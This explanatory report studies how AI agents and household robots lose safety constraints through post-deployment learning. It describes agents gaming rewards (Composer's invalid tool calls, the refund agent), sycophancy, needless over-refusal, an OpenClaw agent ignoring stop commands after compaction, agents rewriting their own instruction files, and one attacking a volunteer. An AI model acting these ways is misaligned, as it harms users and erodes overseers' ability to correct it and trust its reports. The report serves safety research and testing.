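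The agents collected experience on 269 harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues then gave them 269 hazardous instructions, and another model judged the results. The researchers tested two kinds of memory. Agent Workflow Memory extracts its lessons in advance and then stays fixed, while ReasoningBank adds lessons after every task, including failed ones. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent. In the last column, the agent received a longer prompt instead of memories.

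| Model | Before | After, fixed memory | After, growing memory | Longer prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

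With the fixed memory, all seven models became less safe, and their average unsafe rate rose from 22.5% to 30.2%. The increase varied considerably between models. GPT-4o's count of hazardous tasks rose from 57 to 78, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 68 to 77. Agents that browse the web also became less safe. On one test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

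Zhao and colleagues repeated the household safety test every 20 steps as the memory grew. The unsafe rate climbed steeply at first and then stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. They also followed one web agent, built on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its unsafe rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more failures in 657 test cases. This is weak evidence that safety kept declining, but there was no sign of recovery.

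Language models can get worse at a task simply because the prompt is long, so the last column shows a control for length. The experimenters removed the memories and padded the system instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The unsafe rate stayed within about three points of its original value in all five models, so length does not explain the damage. A measurement of information flow inside Qwen3-32B also showed that the memories influenced the output through the deeper layers, where the padding had much less effect.

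In the printed examples, the text that introduces the memories includes a request that the agent discuss whether it will use each one "and then take action". The printed padded prompt, which serves as the control, has no such request. Some of the increase could therefore come from that wording rather than from the lessons.

Annotators also read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one, the agent had to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a lesson about first activating key components such as lighting, which was sensible for a lamp. It cited this lesson as a reason to light the candle and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. In other cases the memory supplied only a general habit, such as working through the steps in order, and the agent used it to plan how to break a window. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent learns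 from harmless experience how to finish tasks, but almost never when not to attempt them.

In a third group of cases, memory mainly helped the agent produce its plan in the right format, so it completed a hazardous task it had previously botched. These cases made up between 18% and 39% of the household failures that memory caused, depending on the model, and the share was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had become more competent rather than less restrained, as had some of Hahm and colleagues' web agents. The household is no safer, but a repair that restores refusals would not address the cause of these failures.

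Household agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons from memory at a time were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

A robot in real use will also receive some hazardous instructions, and its responses will enter its memory. To imitate this, Zhao and colleagues mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the memory recorded the agent carrying them out, the unsafe rate kept rising. When it recorded refusals, the rate stayed much lower, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, a fault known as over-refusal. In the household tests, memories containing both kinds of record gave results in between. A kitchen robot with many stored refusals might refuse to turn on the stove in an empty room, but also refuse to boil an egg while its owner stands beside it.

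### The refund that earned a high rating

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in the refusal rate of a software agent that writes code. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 ordinary programming problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. Before this, it refused 159 of 160 requests to write malicious programs (99.4%), but with the strategies in its context it refused only 87 (54.4%).

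The rate of fully successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced a working malicious program. A tester who counted only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the loss of restraint.

The same team studied agents that learn from customers' reactions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In the medical example, reassurance and deep breathing had earned good ratings, and the agent offered them again to a user who had been shot. The leading models chose the action that had scored well in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did so without the histories.

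Shao and colleagues invented these histories for the test. To see the habit form, they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and asked the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to link refunds with praise and offer them too freely.

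This is a single simulated history with ten questions at each test, so its timing is weak evidence about other agents. But the same sequence could easily occur in a home. For example, a robot that once keeps soup hot in an empty kitchen and is then praised for the dinner would store the same kind of lesson.

By contrast, the change was gradual in two models whose learning went into the weights. Shao and colleagues tested them every ten steps over 200 steps of training with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. The models responded safely to harmful requests less often as training went on, although the coding problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on tasks chosen to match its current ability, refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training but did neither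 afterwards.

A developer who checks a learning system once a month would probably notice a gradual decline before it became severe. Testing on a fixed schedule is less suited to sudden failures like that of the refund agent, which passed one test and failed the next after a single rewarded episode.

Agents can also act unsafely when they reuse tools they built for earlier tasks. In 25 pairs of coding tasks, Shao and colleagues let agents write a tool for a harmless job and then gave them a similar but more sensitive job. On average, 65.5% of the second jobs ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent applied it carelessly. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Agents also judged other people's code poorly. The best of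 six models rejected only 7.3% of software projects with hidden malicious code.

The way a system chooses among its own answers can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that generates three answers and selects the best. Refusals of malicious requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

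The remedies recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%. An explicit warning about unsafe software worked better, raising the best model's rejection rate to 69%.

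Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models gave unsafe responses 90% or 100% of the time with the misleading histories, compared with 0% or 10% without them. The sales comparison is less clear because the same ten models failed 40% to 80% of those cases without any memory. Each field had only ten cases, so one response changes a percentage by ten points.

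The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, gave no unsafe responses in any field, so a capable model can read a history of rewarded shortcuts without copying them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models that became less safe in the simulated household. Evidently, a model that doesn't copy highly rated shortcuts can still become less safe after reading lessons that only describe how to get things done.

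A reminder to treat memories with caution had inconsistent effects on the other models. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but left its rate in customer service at 100%. In two models, unsafe responses in sales became more common.

### Memories that someone has planted

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined a harsher case in *MemEvoBench*, in which the memory contains deliberately misleading entries. They tested nine language models on 108 advice questions about subjects such as health, money and transport, and on 83 tasks with software tools. Most of the misleading entries were plausible and partly true. For example, an entry might contain a claim that coffee cured a headache, but not mention who should avoid coffee. Each test had three rounds, and the agent's answers were added to the memory after each round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised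 risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

On the advice questions, the models' average unsafe rate barely changed over the three rounds without this feedback, going from 76.2% to 77.5% to 75.2%. With the biased feedback, it rose from 76.2% to 84.2% to 85.5%. The bad entries therefore did most of their harm in the first round, and the user's biased feedback caused the later increases. A family that praises punctual dinners and grumbles about delays gives its robot a milder form of this feedback.

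The comparison with agents that had no memory supports this only for the advice questions. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate in the first round was 27.3% without memory and 67% with it. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate was about the same without memory (78.3%) as with it (77.1%). Its rate without memory also rose to 89.2% by the third round, which suggests that the later tasks were harder. The tool results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of memory.

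One failure that Xie and colleagues describe closely resembles the stove example. When an agent's memory holds only the successful outcomes of a risky action, the agent underestimates the risk. A household robot's memory will usually hold only successes, even if nobody tampers with it, because most unattended pots do not catch fire.

Agents did better when they could correct their memories. Xie and colleagues gave them a tool for rewriting misleading entries and, for the advice questions, a web search to check facts. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate on those questions to between 13% and 19%. But with biased feedback, the rate climbed back to 30% by the third round. Most models also got worse at spotting the misleading entries as the rounds went on.

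### From one household to a fleet

Robots that share a memory can spread a weakened constraint without sharing any weights. Suppose one robot stores the lesson that a low simmer needs no supervision. The maker's servers copy the lesson to a common store, and a robot in another city retrieves it because its task also involves soup. The second robot succeeds and adds a supporting entry. To a third robot, the lesson now appears to have independent confirmation, although the second robot was following the first one's lesson.

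Pooling also speeds up extinction. In the stove example, one robot needed seven quiet evenings to lose its caution. If a fleet shares one association, a single quiet evening in each of seven homes brings it below 0.5 for every robot.

A shared record could also make the robots safer, because it captures rare accidents that a single household might not see in decades. If the risk is one fire in 1,000 unattended uses, a fleet with 1,000 such uses in a night has a 63% chance of at least one fire that night. But the fleet learns from the fire only if the report reaches the shared record and outweighs the 999 uses without a fire, and under the learning rule in the example, the report would not outweigh them.

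These fleet examples are only illustrations. Zhao and colleagues tested agents one at a time, so they didn't measure how quickly a bad lesson would spread from one robot to another.

### Notes about the agent's own goals

An agent's memory can hold conclusions as well as records, and some of those conclusions may be about its own instructions. An agent that stores its reflections could therefore end up revising its goals, though this argument is more speculative.

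Suppose the kitchen robot has to choose one evening between serving dinner on time and waiting for someone to come in. It reasons that the stove rule exists to prevent gas leaks, and that this stove is electric. Without a memory, the robot would lose that thought at the end of the session and start the next evening with the goals its makers tested. If it saves the thought, it will treat the question as settled the next time. It may then apply the same reasoning to the deep fryer and save that conclusion too. Each step only interprets a rule, but after enough steps the saved notes influence the robot's goals more than its training does. On this argument, greater ability makes the problem worse, because a more capable agent is better at spotting conflicts between its instructions and finding interpretations that remove them.

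Some agents already edit their own instructions. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, which stores an agent's core behavioural instructions in a text file, SOUL, that the agent can rewrite. Agents built on weaker models read the posts but didn't change the file. Those built on more advanced models revised it without being asked, and MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active. Agents whose file began with strict safety instructions mostly left it unchanged.

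The edits did not make the agents easier to attack. Liu and colleagues gave four models the file that one MiniMax agent had rewritten, then tried 30 attacks using instructions hidden in web pages. The success rate fell in all four models, with the largest drop in Qwen3-32B, from 53% to 33%. In two of the models, only one fewer attack succeeded. The result also reflects what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Agents reading a forum full of complaints about slow service might have made different edits. The test measured resistance to outsiders, so it does not show whether the agents' own priorities had changed.

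There are other reasons to doubt the argument. The robot still interprets every note through its trained weights, and a model with firm dispositions can reject a bad note, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the misleading histories. Reflection can also strengthen a constraint, for instance if the robot works out why the stove rule exists and extends it to a new appliance. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe after reading plain advice about finding objects and following steps, so that harm doesn't require reflection on goals. Their results are evidence that memory changes behaviour, but they don't show an agent reconsidering what it wants.

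People can read notes, unlike changed weights, but the notes may be hard to find. The OpenClaw agents saved what they had learned in six forms, including log files, skill files and changes to Python code, so an owner who checked only the SOUL file would have missed much of it.

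## Recorded cases of drift in deployed systems

Companies and users have recorded unwanted changes of behaviour in released systems, nearly all of them chatbots and software assistants. Few of these cases are drift in the full sense, meaning a lasting, gradual and unapproved change caused by learning. Outsiders usually find the cause hardest to establish.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of a failure that should not be counted as drift. In autumn 2025 its driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in the United States. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on, and Waymo found that a software issue had contributed. The company updated the software in November and notified regulators of a recall in December. NTSB, the US accident investigator,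 puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* lists a further incident on 12 January 2026. Nothing public suggests that the cars learned this behaviour from driving, although failures that continue after several repairs can look like drift. A failure that follows someone's edit to a system's instructions is also excluded, because the system did not learn it.

The table puts the same five questions to seven software cases, some of which fail part of the test.

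| Case | What was learning | From what signal | Over how long | Who noticed | How it was undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Unclear | Messages from Twitter users | Less than a day | The public | Microsoft took it offline |
| Flattery in ChatGPT (2025) | Weights | User ratings, among other rewards | One release, live for about five days | OpenAI, partly through user feedback | OpenAI restored the previous version |
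| "Goblins" in ChatGPT (2025–26) | Weights, across several releases | A reward for a playful style | At least five months | Users and staff | OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data |
| Composer, a coding assistant | Weights | Users' responses to its work | Successive updates, as little as five hours apart | Its developers | They changed the reward |
| ChatGPT in long conversations (2025) | Context only | The conversation itself | One conversation | OpenAI | More training, plus notes on earlier warning signs |
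| "Spiral" personas (2025) | Context, memory and saved text | Users' replies | Weeks to months | An outside observer | Many users chose to keep them |
| MJ Rathbun, a coding agent (2026) | Possibly its own instruction file | Unknown | Unknown | The person it attacked | It went silent after he asked for a shutdown |

### What Tay learned

Tay was a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. Within hours of its release in March 2016, it was posting racist messages. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* gives the popular account, in which Tay refined its model of conversation from users' replies and learned to post such messages from hostile users.

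Microsoft's statements only partly support that account. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that, the day after the launch, the company described Tay as a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Such abuse need not involve learning.

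flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* quotes an analysis by The Verge, whose reporters searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users who had told the bot to "repeat after me". A bot that repeats a sentence on command hasn't necessarily changed. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the repeating was built in or learned. The Guardian did find an offensive answer that no one had dictated, in which Tay brought up Hitler when asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais. But this answer doesn't show whether the idea came from users that day or from older training data.

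Tay is the best-known case but a poor example of drift, because users attacked it deliberately, it ran for less than a day, and how much it learned in that time is unknown.

### User ratings and the flattering update

A much better documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

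OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also added more recent data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also saw individual cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a general effect.

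OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and the model did well on its other tests. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, a weakness the training shared. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

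The flattery appeared in a single release rather than gradually, but nobody had approved it. A kitchen robot that learns from its owner's ratings could go wrong in the same way.

### A habit that grew over several releases

A less serious case fits the definition better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming, so the habit continued, and it grew much stronger with GPT-5.4.

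The second investigation traced the creature words to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

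OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The company attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later training, and the examples made goblins more common still.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had without it. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit, which evidently remained in the weights. It also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and bring the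 words back.

No one was harmed, and a verbal habit is very different from a safety constraint. The learning also took place in OpenAI's training runs rather than in users' homes. Still, a reward meant for one setting changed behaviour in others over several releases, and no test score revealed it. Staff could trace the change because "goblin" is an unusual word and easy to count. It would be harder to trace a robot becoming slightly less careful around stoves, because there would be nothing as easy to search for.

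### An assistant that learns every few hours

Composer, a coding assistant from the company behind Cursor Tab, is closer to a robot that learns in use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. They can release a new version as often as every five hours.

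Composer's reward depended partly on the code edits it made, so it could avoid losing reward for a bad edit by not writing the code. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and it began to edit less often. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. They write that the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

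Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting those calls as failures fixed the problem.

The decline in editing meets almost every part of the test for drift. It was unapproved and built up through repeated learning from real users, though the developers stopped it before it could last. It made Composer do too little rather than too much. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are harder to miss in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is a fair point about an assistant that does too little, but it is less reassuring about a household robot that does too much, because its owner may see no reason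 to complain.

### Long conversations and lasting personas

A chatbot can also lose a constraint during a conversation, with no change to its weights. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The word "degrade" is a little misleading, because the training stays intact. The long conversation presumably comes to influence the answers more than the training does. This loss becomes drift only if it persists beyond the session.

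OpenAI has since reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations after an update to GPT-5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of responses or from 60% to 90%.

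The 2026 update includes a form of memory. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

Other changes outlast the conversation because users want them to. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts, documents chatbots that adopted mystical personas preoccupied with spirals and their own awakening. Cases multiplied at the beginning of April 2025, and the vast majority started with GPT-4o. Many users saved texts that defined a persona so they could bring it back later, and some moved theirs to another company's model.

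Users also attributed the personas to ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats. But that feature arrived on 10 April, after the surge had begun, and the essay's author thinks a model update on 27 March is a likelier cause. The evidence comes mostly from public posts by people eager to show off their persona, with few full transcripts. In those transcripts, the user had often started with a prompt written to produce such a persona, so some of the personas were requested rather than learned. The cases still show a weakness in relying on users to report drift, because the people who saw the change most closely often welcomed it.

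### Agents that rewrite or lose their instructions

The hardest case to classify is MJ Rathbun, an agent built on OpenClaw. In February 2026 it published a long personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used software library. The volunteer investigated the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The agent's SOUL file included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The agent's anonymous operator did not know when that line, or another about championing free speech, had entered the file. The operator also said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on.

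The volunteer estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the agent acted without direction, either the operator had written a combative file or the agent had made it combative through its own edits. He suspects a mixture of the two. Only the agent's own edits would count as drift. A dated history of the file could show who made it combative, but the only independent record covers the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

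An agent can also lose an instruction in its context all at once. The same month, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to ask for approval before acting. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software shortens the agent's context to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's post: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The agent kept acting despite her commands to stop, until she reached the computer it was running on. This was a sudden fault rather than drift, but it could affect any assistant that keeps a constraint only in its context and works long enough to fill that context.

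### No public case of a robot

As of December 2026, no public incident report, recall notice or news story appears to show a physical robot losing a trained constraint because it kept learning after deployment. The possible cases have other explanations. For example, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a humanoid in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand during a test in September 2026. The robot's developers blamed a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

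Waymo's taxis changed their general manner of driving, but the company chose the change, so it was not drift. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian describes a car that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. He guessed correctly that the company had made its cars more aggressive. Waymo wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A pedestrian could not have told by watching whether the change was deliberate or drift.

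The simplest reason for the lack of cases is that few robots learn much after release. Another is that their makers hold the logs, and a robot in a private kitchen has far fewer witnesses than a car on a public road. Even on public roads, where there is plenty of video of Waymo's school-bus failures, the US road safety regulator had to ask the company to document similar incidents. Brady (2025) reports that the regulator considered it highly likely that earlier ones had occurred.

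Incident databases are also poorly suited to recording slow change, because they collect events. The OECD's monitor gathers its cases automatically from news reports, and if a robot becomes a little less careful each month, newspapers have nothing to report until someone gets hurt. Even a dramatic event can be poorly documented. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), dates from almost four months after the event and relies on one news article. It describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds.

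### Frequency and cause

These cases show that unapproved changes happen in released software, but we can't estimate a rate from them without knowing how many learning systems were in use, for how long, and how many of them anyone had checked. The cases became public because a company chose to explain itself or someone affected wrote about it. OpenAI's products account for four of the seven in the table, which may be due more to its enormous number of users and its willingness to publish than to any special tendency to drift. For the same reasons, the absence of robot cases is only weak evidence that robots keep their constraints.

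The evidence on cause is strongest where developers could compare versions or change the suspected signal. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing answers to the same problems, and Composer's editing stabilised once its developers corrected the reward. The explanation for the flattering update is plausible but relies on the company's judgement. For Tay and MJ Rathbun, it isn't even clear from the public record whether the system learned the behaviour. Someone investigating why a kitchen robot had started lighting burners in empty rooms would face the same uncertainty, unless its maker had kept the approved baseline, the later weights and a dated copy of its memory.

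## Deciding what must hold and what may change

Comparing a kitchen robot with its approved baseline can show that it now serves dinner at eight or lights burners in empty rooms, but not whether either change matters. Whoever is responsible for the robot therefore has to sort its behaviours into three groups before release: protected behaviours, which no update may make worse; preferences, which may change whenever the household likes; and skills, which should improve.

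| Protected behaviours | Preferences that may change | Skills that should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run the stove when nobody is in the kitchen | When dinner is ready | Setting the right heat |
| Keep hot pans and knives away from people | How spicy the food is | Carrying a full pan without spilling |
| Keep medicine and cleaners out of a child's reach | Which cupboard the plates go in | Finding things after someone has moved them |
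| Stop when anyone says "stop" | How much the robot talks while it works | Understanding speech in a noisy room |
| Put safety ahead of speed | Which chores come first | Noticing whether someone is in the room |

"Put safety ahead of speed" is a priority rather than a ban, but a robot can lose it without breaking any specific rule.

The groups overlap. Noticing whether someone is in the room is a skill, but the stove rule depends on it, so anyone who updates that skill has to repeat the stove tests. An owner may want the household's pills next to the breakfast plates, which is only a preference until a toddler can reach the table and it becomes a safety issue. When a preference conflicts with a protected behaviour in this way, the protected behaviour has to take priority.

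Safety standards and accident records are a good place to start the list. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew on a British guide to housing hazards, an international guide to child safety and surveys of home-insurance customers. They started with 57 possible causes of harm and kept 17 for their tests. They dropped some because a robot arm on a table can't cause them, and others, including gas leaks and burning clothes, because their simulator can't represent them. That is reasonable for tests, but a robot maker who copied the shorter list would leave out gas leaks, which matter a great deal in a kitchen.

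### Turning a rule into tests

A tester can check the stove rule by building two scenes with the same pot of stock and the same instruction to heat it. The kitchen is empty in one scene, and the owner is sitting at the table in the other. As in HazardArena's paired scenes, the robot needs the same movement to carry out the instruction in both.

The tester also records how far the robot gets. Chen and colleagues log an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, then imminent harm, and finally the completed hazard. On the stove, these stages could be reaching for the knob, starting to turn it and lighting the burner. If the robot grips the knob and its fingers slip, no hazard has occurred, but one may occur the next time its grip improves. A robot passes if it approaches the knob and then withdraws, but lighting the burner and quickly turning it off is a failure,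 at least by Chang and colleagues' standard, which counts any moment in the dangerous state as harm.

Chang and colleagues ran 91 hazardous and 12 harmless scenes in simulation. Some robots used a vision-language-action model, and others used a general vision-language model that chose movements such as "pick" and "place" based on camera images. The hazardous tasks could not be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. A vision-language-action model can't refuse in words, so the team counted staying still as a refusal. The table shows a few of the results, in per cent.

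| Model controlling the robot | Harmless tasks completed | Hazardous tasks refused | Hazardous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.7 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.4 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| π0.5, as released | 19.4 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| π0.5, after more training on harmless tasks | 38.9 | 0.0 | 34.6 |

Qwen3-VL-235B has the safest result in the last column, but it rarely refused and could hardly do anything. The two rows for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, show the same pattern as HazardArena. Training on harmless tasks doubled the model's success on such tasks and nearly doubled the harm it did.

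These tests have to run while the model is controlling a robot. When Chang and colleagues asked whether instructions were risky, ten of the twelve general models correctly identified more than 87% of the hazardous ones. When the models had to act, only two of the twelve refused more than 70% of them. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap with eleven laboratory and household tasks, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. Across six models, the unsafe rate was 14% when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, and 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2% to 80%. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase, and the other three showed no measurable change. Testers may therefore learn very little about what a robot will do by asking it about its stove rule.

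The harmless scenes also reveal needless refusals. In Alt's simulator, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of harmless tasks undone and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. Some of these failures were due to clumsiness. A failed movement command preceded 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks, so a tester has to record why the robot stopped. If a robot needlessly refused to cook one dinner in five, its owner would soon look for a way to switch the rule off.

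Alt's design suggests two more scenes for the stove rule. In one, the robot has a safe way to get dinner made, such as calling the owner in from the next room. When Alt's tasks included a safe route, the unsafe rate under robot control fell from 40% to 25%, but the models took that route only 29% of the time. In the other, the robot declines and the owner insists. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 runs under robot control, but in another 54 it gave way after the operator pushed back. Across all the models, about three quarters of such reversals came after the first reassurance, which contained no new information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave way, but they also left the most harmless work undone.

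Simulation limits what all these tests can show. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots and other embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators. Chang and colleagues' simulator has no heat or fire, so their software checks for dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. A maker should repeat at least some of the paired scenes in a real test kitchen, with stand-ins for the people.

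### Where to let the robot learn

A maker can also limit where learning takes place by freezing the main model and putting new learning into small modules that plug into it. Apple uses this arrangement on its phones. According to Grover and colleagues, iOS 18 adds LoRA modules to a model with roughly three billion weights. If a module causes trouble, the maker can remove it and restore the tested model exactly.

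But while a module is attached, it can change anything the robot does. Of the four HazardArena models that became more dangerous as they improved, three had learned through LoRA modules. The extra training that made π0.5 more harmful in Chang and colleagues' tests also used LoRA. Developers can also merge a module into the main weights, as Chen and colleagues did before testing. After that, they can no longer detach it and need a saved copy of the original weights to undo the change.

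With a text memory, the household can correct the robot without an engineer. If the robot has stored "dinner at eight", the owner can read the note and change it. It is harder to predict how a note will affect the robot's behavior. A lesson only about switching on lights led one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated agents to plan to put a burning candle in a cabinet. An owner checking the memory would probably have approved that lesson.

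Full weight updates can improve skills that no written note can describe, such as judging the feel of a stiff jar lid, and they have more room for new skills than a small module does. But nobody can read such an update, or remove one bad lesson from it and keep the rest.

For the kitchen helper, the table of behaviours suggests storing preferences in readable memory and new skills in modules that the maker tests. Full updates can be rare and come only from the maker. This makes mistakes easier to find and undo. But any of the three kinds of learning can still weaken the stove rule, so it makes sense to enforce some constraints outside the part that learns.

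### Filters outside the learner

A *safety filter* is separate software that checks each command from the policy and changes it if necessary before the robot moves. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. *VLSA* (2025) describes such a filter for vision-language-action models.

Suppose the robot is carrying a hot pan and has to stay at least 0.3 metres from a toddler. If d is the distance between them in metres, the function can be

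h = d − 0.3

The filter then limits how quickly h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

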